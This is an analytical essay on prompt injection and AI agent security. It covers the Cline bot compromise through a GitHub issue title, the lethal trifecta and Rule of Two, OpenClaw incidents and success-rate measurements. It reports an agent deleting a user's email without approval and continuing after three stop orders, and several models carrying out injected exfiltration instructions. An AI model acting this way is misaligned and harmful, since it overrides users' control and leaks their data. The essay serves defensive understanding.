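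A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Capabilities, which Hardy's subtitle mentions, solve his case cleanly. A capability is a reference to a file that also grants the right to use it. If users must give the compiler a capability instead of just a file name, a user who can't write to the billing file can't direct the compiler's output there.

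David C of the NCSC recommends thinking of prompt injection as a confused deputy problem instead of a form of code injection. An agent is a deputy with its owner's access, and a stranger's email can get it to use that access for the stranger. But he calls language models "inherently confusable", because he doesn't expect a repair like Hardy's to work. The compiler received the user's file name as a separate piece of text, so its designers could attach the user's permission to it. A model produces a tool call from everything in its context at once, so there is no separate piece to attach a permission to.

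"Inherently" may prove too strong, given the progress on training models to separate the two, but it is still a useful assumption for someone building an agent today. David C in effect advises builders to ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to treat that as the possible damage from an injection. If the builder can't accept that damage, he says, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job. Cline's developers could have asked what an attacker could do with their new bot's tools in December 2025, and the answer would have been alarming.

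### The attack on Cline

Cline is an open-source coding assistant whose developers had recently celebrated five million installs. They work in public on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request). On December 21, 2025, they added a bot to sort new issues and give a first reply. Whenever someone opened an issue, GitHub's automation service started a session of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with the issue's title in its prompt. The settings let any GitHub user trigger the bot, which could write files, fetch web pages and run commands.

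In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) describes finding the flaw later that month. He tested it on a copy of the project, using issue titles that presented a harmful step as routine preparation for the bot's work. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, followed the instructions in the title in every attempt. Khan doesn't give the number of attempts, so we can't calculate a reliable success rate, but the attack didn't depend on a weak model or a lucky run. The model also had no chance to inspect the contents of the harmful step before the machine ran them.

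Cline's developers had taken some precautions. The bot's job could read the project's code but not change it, and the only valuable secret it could directly access was the API key for Claude. The credentials for publishing new versions of Cline belonged to a separate job that ran every night. But the two jobs shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time. Willison explains in a note on the attack that someone who controlled the bot could use the cache to get into the nightly job. That job's credentials, which were meant for test versions, could also publish the versions that everyone used.

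Khan reported all this on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He wrote to one of Cline's developers on January 8, messaged the chief executive on January 18 and emailed again on February 7. He got no answer apart from an automatic reply with a ticket number.

Someone else had noticed in the meantime. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed what this person did from a public archive of GitHub activity, using a set of AI security tools called Raptor. He found that an unknown person had copied Cline's project on January 28 (the evening of January 27 in the eastern United States) and opened a hostile issue 12 minutes later. They closed it after about five minutes and changed its title to something innocent. The account's name imitated one that GitHub uses for its own automation, and the account was gone by the time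 Bargury looked for it.

The hostile issue title closely resembled Khan's. Khan had run his tests in a public repository, where his trial issues had been visible since January 2, and Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found the method by watching Khan's public activity. That is uncomfortable for Khan, who was trying to keep the details private while he waited for Cline to respond. It doesn't excuse Cline much, since the company had had his report for almost four weeks by the time of the attack.

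From January 31 to February 3, Cline's nightly release job failed in an odd way that Khan recognised. The failures looked like traces of a tool he had published to demonstrate this sort of attack. He thought somebody had got into the cache, and hoped it was another researcher.

Khan went public on February 9. Cline removed the bot within half an hour and started replacing its credentials. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the team then deleted the wrong credential for npm, the registry where it publishes its command-line version, and the exposed one kept working. The team checked a management page that showed no active credentials, but that page didn't list the exposed one.

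A day later, an anonymous emailer told Khan that they held valid Cline credentials. Khan alerted Cline, which replied on February 11 that it had revoked every old credential and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, somebody used a credential that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Installing that version also installed OpenClaw.

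According to grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, the monitoring company StepSecurity flagged the release after about 14 minutes. It still stayed up for roughly eight hours, until Cline published a clean version, withdrew the bad one and revoked the right credential. Users downloaded the bad release about 4,000 times in those eight hours.

### The article's version

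Krebs covered the Cline attack in only a few lines, writing that it had left thousands of systems with "a rogue instance of OpenClaw with full system access", installed without consent. The lack of consent is beyond dispute, but most of the rest of his account needs some correction.

The package was the project's own, genuine OpenClaw. Cline compared its bad release with the previous one and found that the program was byte-for-byte identical and the only addition was an instruction to install OpenClaw. OSV's public vulnerability record, *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), also describes OpenClaw as legitimate and its installation as unauthorised. "Rogue" is fair if it means uninvited, but a reader could easily take it to mean a version that an attacker had altered and controlled.

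"Thousands of systems" comes from the download count. One developer can download a package several times, and automated build machines download packages too. So the number of people who ended up with OpenClaw on their own computers may have been well below 4,000, and nobody seems to have published a better figure.

Installing OpenClaw does not by itself give anyone a working agent. Somebody still has to connect it to a language model and give it accounts to work with, and the bad release did neither. grith correctly writes that OpenClaw "could" run commands and set itself up to survive a restart, but that isn't evidence that any of the unrequested copies did so. Cline found no sign that anyone had accessed user data.

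Krebs also wrote that the attacker had got the malicious package into Cline's nightly release process, which then published it as an official update. But according to the sources, the attacker used the nightly process to steal a credential, and about three weeks later somebody used that credential to publish the malicious version from outside the process. Nobody altered Cline's code or its editor extensions, which have far more users than the command-line program.

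Krebs states the link between the January issue and the February release as fact. It is an inference, though a good one. Khan writes that the publisher was "presumably" the person who had exploited the flaw, and Bargury has high confidence in the connection. Their evidence is the hostile issue, the strange failures in the release job a few days later, the anonymous claim to hold working credentials, and the use of such a credential on February 17. Nobody has published a record of the credential leaving Cline's systems, and Bargury couldn't recover the program that the January attacker ran. Khan's tests and his tool were both public, so someone else could have used the same route, in which case prompt injection would still have been the way in.

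The published timelines disagree in two places. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. That can't be quite right, because the bot had been gone since February 9 and the thief must have taken the credential before then. grith says Cline discovered its mistake with the credential on February 11. Cline and Khan both date the discovery to February 17, and only that date explains why the credential still worked that morning.

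Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter making a point. The payload was relatively harmless, and the same account had just been probing a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. Even if that is right, installing a powerful program on strangers' computers was an odd way to make the point.

### Which change would have stopped it

Khan's first recommendation was to stop the bot from running commands and writing or editing files. A bot that sorts bug reports can do its job by reading files and using a few specific GitHub functions. The model would still have received the hostile title and might still have tried to follow it, but the worst outcome would probably have been a mislabelled issue or a silly reply. This change alone would have stopped the attack at its first step and left the bot almost as useful. Limiting who could trigger the bot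 would also have worked, but the bot was meant to answer the public.

Separating the release process would have stopped the attack one step later. If the nightly job had not used the shared cache, the attacker would have controlled a temporary machine with little worth stealing. Separate credentials for test and regular versions would have helped less on their own, because the attacker could still have stolen the test credential and published a malicious test version. Only people who had chosen to try test versions would have received it.

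grith argues that another measure would have been enough by itself: npm's newer publishing method, which replaces long-lived credentials with proof that a release came from a particular automated job. Cline has since adopted it. It would have prevented the release on February 17, because there would have been no old credential lying around. But the January attacker had apparently got their own program running inside the release job, the very place from which the new method allows publishing. They might have been able to publish something that same night.

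Revoking the right credential on February 9 would also have prevented the February release, though the theft had already happened. Cline was lucky that the thief waited, because for perhaps ten days before that date they could have published anything, including, it seems, an update to the editor extension that millions of developers had installed. The easiest remedy would have been to read Khan's report in the first week of January, before any attacker had touched the project.

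A better model also belongs on the list, but Khan's tests give little reason to think one was available to Cline. Opus 4.5 was among the strongest models at the time.

### How much of the harm came from the missing line

The attacker got in because the agent had no line between data and code. If Cline had sorted its issues with a conventional program that looked for keywords, the program would have filed each one under some heading, whatever its title contained. Cline instead used an agent that might take a title as an instruction. The attacker could not have done the harm without that, so Krebs was right to use the case as an example.

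How far the attacker got depended on human decisions and mistakes. In its post-mortem, Cline compares its setup to giving every GitHub user the ability to run commands on its machine, and people chose those permissions. A shared cache, overly broad credentials, an unread report and a botched revocation let the attacker get further. Companies made all of these mistakes before language models existed. Khan and Snyk both say that the separate weaknesses were well known and that their combination made them dangerous.

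On January 27, a day before turning to Cline, the same account tried to exploit a script in New Relic's test project that pasted the name of a branch (a named line of work in a project) straight into a command. This was the old kind of injection, which involves ordinary software and no model, and a programmer can fix it completely by handling the name as data. The attacker then used an issue title in much the same way against Cline, which had no equivalent fix for how its bot read titles. Cline could still limit what the bot was able to do after reading one, and those limits largely determined whether a malicious title led to a misfiled bug report or 4,000 downloads.

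## The lethal trifecta, and which of the article's incidents involve the line at all

The attack on Cline got as far as the bot's access allowed. Krebs gave his readers a simple way to check an agent's access, the "lethal trifecta", which comes from Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An agent has the trifecta if it combines:

- access to its user's private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which text or images under an attacker's control could reach the model
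- a way to communicate externally that someone could use to steal data

According to Willison, an attacker can easily trick such an agent into fetching private data and sending it to the attacker. His test assumes that the model can't reliably identify the source of its instructions, so the user only has to check what the agent can reach.

### A mailbox, a browser and a way to send messages

Suppose an OpenClaw owner connects a mailbox and lets the agent browse the web and send email and chat messages. The mailbox contains private data, such as contracts and password-reset links. It is also a source of untrusted content, because anyone who knows the address can write to it. Willison imagines an email asking the assistant to forward its user's password resets to a stranger and then delete them. If the owner asks for a summary of new mail, the agent reads this message with the rest. If the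 model follows it, the stranger can take over any account whose password can be reset by email.

The theft fails if any one of the three conditions is missing. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot. If the bot reads mail only from trusted senders, the planted text never enters its context. If it runs in a test environment with no real mail, it has nothing worth stealing. If it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft, the stolen text can't reach the attacker.

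On a real OpenClaw this is harder than it sounds, because the three tools don't match the three conditions one to one. If an owner stops the agent from sending email and chat messages, it can still leak data through the browser by requesting a web address that contains the data. (Willison counts loading an image, or giving the user a link to click, as ways to leak data for the same reason.) If the owner disconnects the browser instead, strangers' emails still come in. If the owner disconnects the mailbox, the agent still has access to the files on the machine, which OpenClaw's main session can read by default.

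Sometimes the agent's task requires the same channel through which data can leak. In an example from Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026), a user asks the agent to research a topic and turn the results into social media posts. One of the web pages contains a hidden instruction, and the agent publishes the user's secrets in the posts. The user can't remove the agent's ability to publish without giving up the task, so the realistic options are to keep secrets away from that agent or to read the posts before they go out.

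Willison listed 14 earlier cases in which researchers had found holes of this kind, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. But no vendor can do this for users who combine tools from different makers. Willison advises those users to avoid the trifecta entirely, though an OpenClaw owner would have to give up a lot to do so.

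### Harm without theft

The trifecta covers only data theft, which Willison called its one problem in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). An email can get an agent to delete a folder or pay a false invoice without any private data leaving. Jin and colleagues list destructive actions as a separate attacker goal, alongside stealing data and redirecting the agent's task. An owner who blocked every outgoing message would be safe by Willison's test but could still lose a whole mailbox to one hostile email.

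Meta published its Rule of Two on October 31, 2025 to cover these cases as well. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for instance by deleting a file or making a payment. If a task needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does. Meta offers the rule as a stopgap until researchers find a way to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The name comes from a 2019 guideline for Google's Chromium browser. *Chromium Docs*, as quoted by Willison (2025), tells programmers to pick no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

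The hostile email can delete a mailbox only if the agent has all three of Meta's properties, so the rule covers this attack. Willison liked the rule but soon pointed out that an agent with only A and C can still cause harm, even though Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter much to its user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

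Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule more or less correct by definition, but then someone has to decide which systems are sensitive, and that's easy to get wrong. Cline's developers might well have said their bot lacked B because it couldn't change the project's code, overlooking the shared cache.

### Memory as a fourth condition

In January 2026, Palo Alto Networks proposed adding persistent memory to Willison's list as a fourth item. An attacker could split an instruction into pieces that each look harmless, wait for the agent to save them, and have them take effect together weeks later. The company also complained that OpenClaw stored text from web pages, the owner's commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no levels of trust and no expiry.

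The memory experiments in the previous section showed that the danger is real. But theft doesn't require memory, as it does the other three conditions. A single email can make an agent with no memory give away its owner's data, while an agent with no way to communicate can't leak anything, however long its memory. Palo Alto Networks also calls memory an "accelerant", which seems more accurate.

Memory causes trouble for the Rule of Two because Meta applies the rule to one session at a time and treats a new session as a fresh start. Suppose OpenClaw reads web pages in one session, with no access to mail, and answers private mail in the next, with no access to the web or to strangers' messages. Both sessions would seem to satisfy the rule, yet a note saved in the first could direct what the agent does in the second. Counting such notes as untrustworthy input would solve this without adding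 a fourth property, but the software would have to track where each note came from.

### Two questions for the article's incidents

Krebs introduced the lethal trifecta near the end of his article, after the incidents, and didn't apply it to any of them. It wouldn't have sorted them very well, because several didn't involve stolen data. It is more useful to ask whether there was an attacker and whether text that the agent read as content changed what it did. An incident supports the claim about data and code only if such text changed what the agent did.

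Krebs began with an incident in Summer Yue's inbox that involved no attacker. Yue had tried OpenClaw on a small test inbox, and it had worked well. She then told it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. The agent started deleting messages without her approval. The phrase "confirm before acting", which Krebs quotes, was her later summary of the instruction.

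Yue says, in an explanation Willison reproduces, that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that her instruction was lost in the process. A model can take only so much text at once. When a conversation gets close to that limit, Dataconomy explains, the software replaces the older part with a summary. The model no longer has access to anything the summary leaves out.

The screenshots that Yue posted fit her explanation. One of the agent's commands included a comment about deleting everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its "keep list". So the agent still had the task of sorting mail and a list of messages to keep, and seems to have lost only the order to wait. A summary that kept the goal but dropped that condition would have this effect. But nobody appears to have published the summary, so the explanation remains Yue's account, and the AI Incident Database's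 *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her.

Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going when she told it to stop. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she asked what it was doing and then sent three increasingly blunt orders to stop. She then ran to the computer to stop it by hand. Her orders were new, so an earlier summary can't have dropped them. OpenClaw may have held her messages until the agent finished what it was doing, but that is a guess.

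The emails affected the agent's behaviour only through their length, since any mail of the same bulk would have triggered compaction. The incident still resembles prompt injection in one way, because Yue's instruction was just more text in the same limited space as the mail, and the mail displaced it. A database, by contrast, doesn't lose a query because a table is too big. But Yue's agent lost a real instruction rather than following a false one, as it would in an injection. Better separation of data and code might not have protected her inbox, but a confirmation step enforced by the surrounding software would have. Tom's Hardware notes that text in OpenClaw's memory file survives compaction, so she could also have put the instruction there, though the model would still have had to obey it.

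Meta says that its Rule of Two isn't sufficient protection against agents' mistakes, but the rule would have helped here. Yue's agent could read mail from strangers, access private data and delete things, so under the rule it needed a person's approval to act.

### Control panels open to the internet

The exposed servers Jamieson O'Reilly described resulted from misconfiguration. OpenClaw has a control page that the owner opens in a browser. By default, only the owner's machine can reach it, but some owners had put theirs on the public internet. O'Reilly said that anyone who got into a badly configured control page could read the agent's passwords and keys, along with months of private messages.

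The published counts are much higher than the hundreds he found in a quick search, but they mostly count pages that can be reached from the internet, which is less serious than pages open to anyone. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 reachable control pages on January 31, 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most of them required a token, a kind of password, before a visitor could see or do anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports a later count of 40,214 by the company SecurityScorecard, which considered 63 percent of the deployments it observed vulnerable. It is unclear how many servers a stranger could get into without a password.

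An intruder can get in through an open control page without confusing the model. O'Reilly told 404 Media that misconfigured logins and exposed administration pages are "as old as the web itself". Once inside, the intruder can send the agent orders that appear to come from the owner, and the agent would be right to follow them if they did. The software has failed to identify the person, which is a separate problem from confusing data with instructions.

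This example fits Krebs's line between co-worker and insider threat much better, because the agent would still look like a trusted assistant from outside while an intruder was using it. O'Reilly pointed out that an intruder could send data out through the agent's existing connections in a way that looks like normal traffic. They could also hide or change messages before the owner sees them.

### The most popular skill on ClawHub

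O'Reilly's ClawHub experiment mainly demonstrates a software supply chain problem, in which an attacker reaches people through something they install from a source they trust. He published a skill called "What Would Elon Do" and found that ClawHub counted downloads without checking whether they came from the same person. According to The Stack, he inflated the count to more than 4,000, which made the skill look like the most popular on ClawHub. Real developers in seven countries then downloaded it, and when they used it, it showed them a harmless message saying he had got in.

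Fake popularity is an old trick, and O'Reilly compared it to fake reviews on Amazon. But he thought skills made the problem worse because they are harder to check. A cautious user of ordinary software can read the code before running it. A skill file, he told The Stack, may look like innocent prose, and what matters is how the model interprets it.

The malicious skills found around that time were mostly cruder than this. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, found its first one within minutes, and the harmful part was often in plain view in the first paragraph of the instruction file. For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public registries and sharing sites. Of these, 86.3 percent listed another program as a requirement, often with a name like "openclaw-agent", and that program was malware. About four-fifths of the 703 came from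 two accounts. *MalSkillBench* found almost no prompt injection among them.

That count depends on how one classifies a written instruction. Guo and colleagues' example of prompt injection is a skill for Google Workspace whose list of prerequisites tells the agent to download and run a program. This seems hard to distinguish from the fake prerequisites in the 86.3 percent. The malware is code, but a line of English gets the agent to fetch it. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 98,380 skills from other registries and confirmed that 157 were malicious. The attackers mainly used either code that stole passwords and keys or instructions that manipulated the agent, and the two tended not to occur together.

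Harmful prose is also harder to detect than harmful code. The best specialised detector that Guo and colleagues tested found 98.4 percent of the skills with injected code but did far worse on those with injected instructions. ClawHub added automatic scanning after the first wave of malware, but between February and May 2026 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found five malicious skills there that nothing had blocked, including one with a file too large for the scanners to check. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 skills and found that they disagreed on 23,702, or 38 percent.

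For the agent, a malicious skill doesn't really involve the line between data and code, because a skill consists of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow. But the owner may mistake the skill for documentation when it works like a program, and in that sense Krebs's phrase fits. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) says that some skills even "quietly reprogram" what the agent does the next time it starts.

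O'Reilly ran another ClawHub experiment, which Krebs didn't mention, that mixed data and code more literally. He uploaded a picture file containing a script, and the script ran. 404 Media reports that he used it to play a song from *The Matrix* while lobsters danced around a picture of him. No language model was involved, and programmers have known about this type of flaw since the late 1990s.

### Instructions in a database field

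Orca Security warns that an intruder could plant instructions in data fields that a company's agents fetch. This clearly fits the claim about data and code, because text that an agent should treat only as content lets an attacker change what the agent does. Suppose the intruder controls a minor account that can edit the notes on customer records, and an agent with much wider access reads those notes every night to prepare a report. The intruder writes an instruction in a note, and the agent follows it with permissions that the intruder never had. The case is very close to the surname field in the SQL example, except that the company can't fix it with a parameterised query.

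The trifecta covers this case only if we read its terms slightly broadly. This attacker is already inside, so the agent can deliver stolen data to any shared folder the attacker can open, even if the company has cut the agent off from the internet and concluded that it can't communicate externally. Likewise, the company's own database counts as untrusted content if a compromised account can write to it. Krebs quotes Orca's description of what attackers could do but doesn't mention a case in which they had done it.

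### Attackers and amateurs with AI

The attack on FortiGate firewalls that Amazon Web Services described doesn't involve the line between data and code. The attacker used AI services to look for exposed management ports and accounts protected only by weak passwords. In one case they gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, including working logins, and asked for a plan to get further in. The model used the layout as data and followed the request as an instruction, as its user intended, so perfect separation of the two would have made no difference.

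In Krebs's account, Moltbook, the site whose creator wrote none of its code, doesn't involve the line between data and code either. He mentions that agents there found and fixed a bug, which isn't an attack.

Krebs could have made a stronger point with Moltbook. Tenable, another security company, explains that the agents check in every four hours to read posts. This makes the site a very convenient place for prompt injection, because it regularly feeds strangers' text to agents, some of which have access to their owners' mail and files. Censys mentions early signs of agents there trying to manipulate one another, but says it was unclear how much of this was a performance.

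| Incident in the article | Was there an attacker? | Did text read as content change what the agent did? | Which blurred line it illustrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | No | Only through its length | Co-worker and insider threat |
| Exposed control panels | Anyone who got in | No, an intruder gives orders as the owner | Co-worker and insider threat |
| ClawHub experiment | Yes, a researcher | Not strictly, since owners install skills as instructions | Data and code, in part |
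| Cline | Yes | Yes | Data and code |
| Moltbook | No | Not in Krebs's account | Expert and novice |
| FortiGate firewalls | Yes | No | Expert and novice |
| Orca's scenario | Yes, a hypothetical one | Yes | Data and code, and co-worker and insider threat |

Only Cline and Orca's scenario clearly support the claim about data and code, and only the attack on Cline had really happened. Most of the other examples illustrate the other two blurred lines Krebs set out to describe, so this isn't a fault in the article. But it does mean a model that never mistook content for an instruction would help in only some of the cases. Cline's bot would have kept sorting bug reports, and Orca's planted notes would have been harmless. The owners of the open control panels and the 600 firewalls would have been no safer, and Yue might still have had to run to her computer.

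## Can better models tell instructions from content? The measurements

Nobody has built a model that never mistakes content for instructions, and the NCSC doubts that anyone can, but training might still make the mistake rare enough not to matter in practice. Researchers can test this by attacking an agent many times and counting how many attacks succeed. Published results range from no successes in more than 6,000 attempts to about four in five, and much of the difference comes from what the tests measured.

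### Six thousand emails and no leak

The most encouraging result comes from a public challenge. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes offering a prize to anyone who could get his OpenClaw assistant, Fiu, to reveal the contents of a secrets file by emailing it. The challenge reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none of them got the secrets.

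Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, which the company had trained to resist prompt injection. Irarrázaval added a few lines to Fiu's instructions forbidding it to reveal credentials, change its own files, run commands or send data out because of anything in an email. People posed as administrators and auditors, invented emergencies and wrote in several languages. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. Irarrázaval saw the model repeatedly refer back to the added lines in its reasoning. The lines may have helped a lot, but the challenge didn't test the model without them, so it's hard to say how much.

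Fiu had an easier job than a working assistant. Irarrázaval had told it not to reply to emails, because answering all of them would have cost too much (he spent more than $500 on model fees as it was). Fiu could still send email, but an attacker first had to persuade it to reply. Its silence also gave attackers very little to learn from. Irarrázaval thinks a 20-email exchange is more dangerous than 20 separate attempts, and he would have had Fiu answer everyone if he'd had unlimited credits.

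The agent also seems to have recognised that it was being tested. After about 500 emails, it wrote in its memory that the volume pointed to a coordinated security exercise rather than ordinary malicious activity. People had also written to congratulate it on reaching the top of Hacker News. A real attacker's email would normally arrive among invoices and newsletters, with nothing to alert the agent.

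At first Fiu read its mail in batches. When the first few emails in a batch were obvious attacks, it became more likely to treat the rest as attacks too, so a clever email could fail because of the ones before it. Irarrázaval then gave each email a fresh context. He doesn't say how many emails Fiu had processed by then, or whether it kept loading the note about a security exercise from its memory.

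Very little of this mail could have been ordinary business, so the challenge couldn't measure how much Fiu's caution would inconvenience a normal user. When someone sent Fiu a screenshot to congratulate it, Fiu remarked that the praise might be an attempt to build rapport before asking for secrets. That suspicion is reasonable in an inbox full of attackers, but few people would want an assistant to treat their friends this way.

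Fiu's instructions also named the file that everyone was trying to get. We can't tell from the result whether an email could have made Fiu do something else, such as save a false memory. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, false memories of that kind made the same model much easier to misuse.

Irarrázaval was less worried about prompt injection afterward, though he still wouldn't trust an agent with arbitrary permissions. He suspected that smaller or less capable models would have done worse.

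### The same software with six models

A March 2026 test of OpenClaw gives some support to that suspicion. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw with six models on 47 hostile scenarios, allowing up to three turns of conversation in each. They counted how many scenarios each model blocked without added protection. They also looked separately at one indirect injection, with and without an extra layer of checks.

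| Model | Scenarios blocked, out of 47 | Response to the indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 (83.0%) | Refused both times |
| Qwen3 Max | 32 (68.1%) | Refused both times |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 23 (48.9%) | Varied |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13 (27.7%) | Carried it out both times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 (23.4%) | Carried it out both times |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 (17.0%) | Carried it out both times |

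The surrounding software was the same throughout, so the models account for the gap of 66 percentage points between the best and worst results. An OpenClaw owner can change the model in the settings, and few other changes are likely to make so much difference for so little effort.

However, most of the 47 scenarios don't test whether a model can tell instructions from content. In many of them, the harmful request comes directly from the user. Three scenarios involve requests to read files outside the agent's working folder, and even Claude blocked only one of those. As Shan and colleagues point out, such a request looks like legitimate file access. A user might have a good reason to make it, and a model that complies hasn't mistaken content for instructions.

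The indirect injection test is much closer to Krebs's claim. The user asks for a summary of a file, and the file contains an instruction to send the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords and keys, to an outside server. Three of the six models followed the instruction. But the result comes from one scenario and a couple of runs per model. A model that followed such instructions half the time would still refuse both times in a quarter of two-run tests, so the refusals by Claude and Qwen can't establish a low failure rate.

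*Taming OpenClaw*, also from March, includes a case in which an instruction in a web page replaced the user's task and the agent produced the attacker's text. The paper presents its case studies as demonstrating the "prevalence and severity" of such threats, but a single success shows only that the attack is possible. Measuring how common it is requires counting the failures too.

### What Anthropic reports about its own models

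Anthropic reports how often these attacks succeed in its system cards, the long reports on abilities, risks and test results that it publishes with new models. The card for Opus 4.6, the model behind Fiu, came out in February 2026, and VentureBeat highlighted two very different results from it. Without extra safeguards, the attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen with extended thinking switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance that the attack had succeeded was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

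So "Opus 4.6 resists prompt injection" means little unless we know what kind of work the agent is doing. An OpenClaw agent can run commands, read mail and control a browser, so its owner may use it for several kinds of work. The rate that matters to that owner is the one for the kind of work in which the agent is most vulnerable, because an attacker can choose where to leave the injected instructions.

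The figures for later models look better at first sight. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed their June card, reports that adaptive attacks on coding succeeded 0.41 percent of the time, compared with 2.09 percent for the earlier Opus 4.8. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts to what has failed so far. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

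That is a fivefold improvement, but its significance depends on what the percentage measures. If 0.41 percent is the chance of success per attempt, then 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once 56 percent of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts succeeded, the model is very hard to attack in this setting.

These scores don't form a reliable trend across releases. Opus 4.6 scored zero on coding in February and the later Opus 4.8 scored 2.09 percent, probably because Anthropic made the test harder rather than the model worse. Not every release improves on the last, either. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in resisting attacks on agents, with scores between the two on coding and computer-use tests. However, it got the best result yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company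 that tests AI systems by attacking them. Among the smaller models, Anthropic reports a clear gain in resistance from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

Anthropic has released several models since then. The latest is Fable 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The rates above date from the first half of 2026, so current models may well do better. But they would have to do much better when operating a screen before an owner could ignore the problem there.

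### The web page that Claude Code summarised

At the end of August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a much worse result. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he asked Claude Code to summarise a web page he had prepared, and in up to 80 percent of his attempts it ran an attacker's code on the user's machine. The model was Opus 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), from July, presents as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, so an old or weak model doesn't explain the result. Claude Code was in Auto Mode, which had been the default since mid-August. In this mode a classifier decides whether to allow the agent's actions, so that the user doesn't have to approve each one.

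Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was "working as designed". This answer has some merit, because the model had not mistaken content for an instruction. Willison (2026) first discussed the attack as a prompt injection, but corrected this three days later after a reader pointed out that the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the site. He now calls it a "confused environment" attack, because the harm came from the environment the agent was working in. The 80 percent therefore does not measure how often the model fails to tell instructions from content, and comparing it directly with Irarrázaval's zero would be wrong.

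It does count against the idea that telling instructions from content would be enough. As in the later processor exploits, the attacker didn't need to pass content off as an instruction. The difference probably matters little to a user who asked for a summary and got an intruder's program.

Anthropic's answer is less convincing as a defence of Auto Mode. Willison says the company had put a lot of faith in it as protection against prompt injection and had made bold claims for it. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude detected that something was wrong and tried to stop the hostile program, but Auto Mode blocked the attempt, which is a design flaw if Auto Mode is meant to work that way.

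Counting attempts gives a carefully built attack the same weight as a casual one. Rehberger has spent years attacking AI agents and carefully built one attack for one product, while many of the people who emailed Fiu were presumably making a casual attempt after seeing the challenge on Hacker News.

### What repeated attempts add up to

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − p, so the chance that all of n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

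1 − (1 − p)^n

This grows quickly even when p is small:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |

Someone who can send 1,000 emails to a model that resists 99.8 percent of attacks will probably succeed at least once. Sending them costs almost nothing, and an OpenClaw that checks its inbox every half hour will read them all without its owner noticing.

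The same formula can be run backwards to find out what Irarrázaval's result rules out. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no success in 6,000 attempts would be (1 − p)^6000. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.05 percent. Any higher rate would have produced at least one leak more than 95 percent of the time, so statisticians would say that the result rules out rates above 0.05 percent with 95 percent confidence. (A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of attempts. A clean record over just 200 attempts rules out only rates above 1.5 percent.)

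The true rate could be far below 0.05 percent, or even zero. But if it were 0.05 percent, another 1,000 emails would have a 39 percent chance of getting the secrets out. The 6,000 failures don't rule out that risk even if we accept every assumption in the calculation, and two of those assumptions are clearly false.

One assumption is that the attempts were independent. Twenty variations on one idea, sent by one person in four minutes, will tend to fail for the same reason. If we count each of the 2,000 participants as a single attempt, the upper limit triples to 0.15 percent, and the chance of a leak in 1,000 further attempts rises to as much as 78 percent. Fiu's growing suspicion also weakens the assumption, since an early email could make a later one less likely to succeed.

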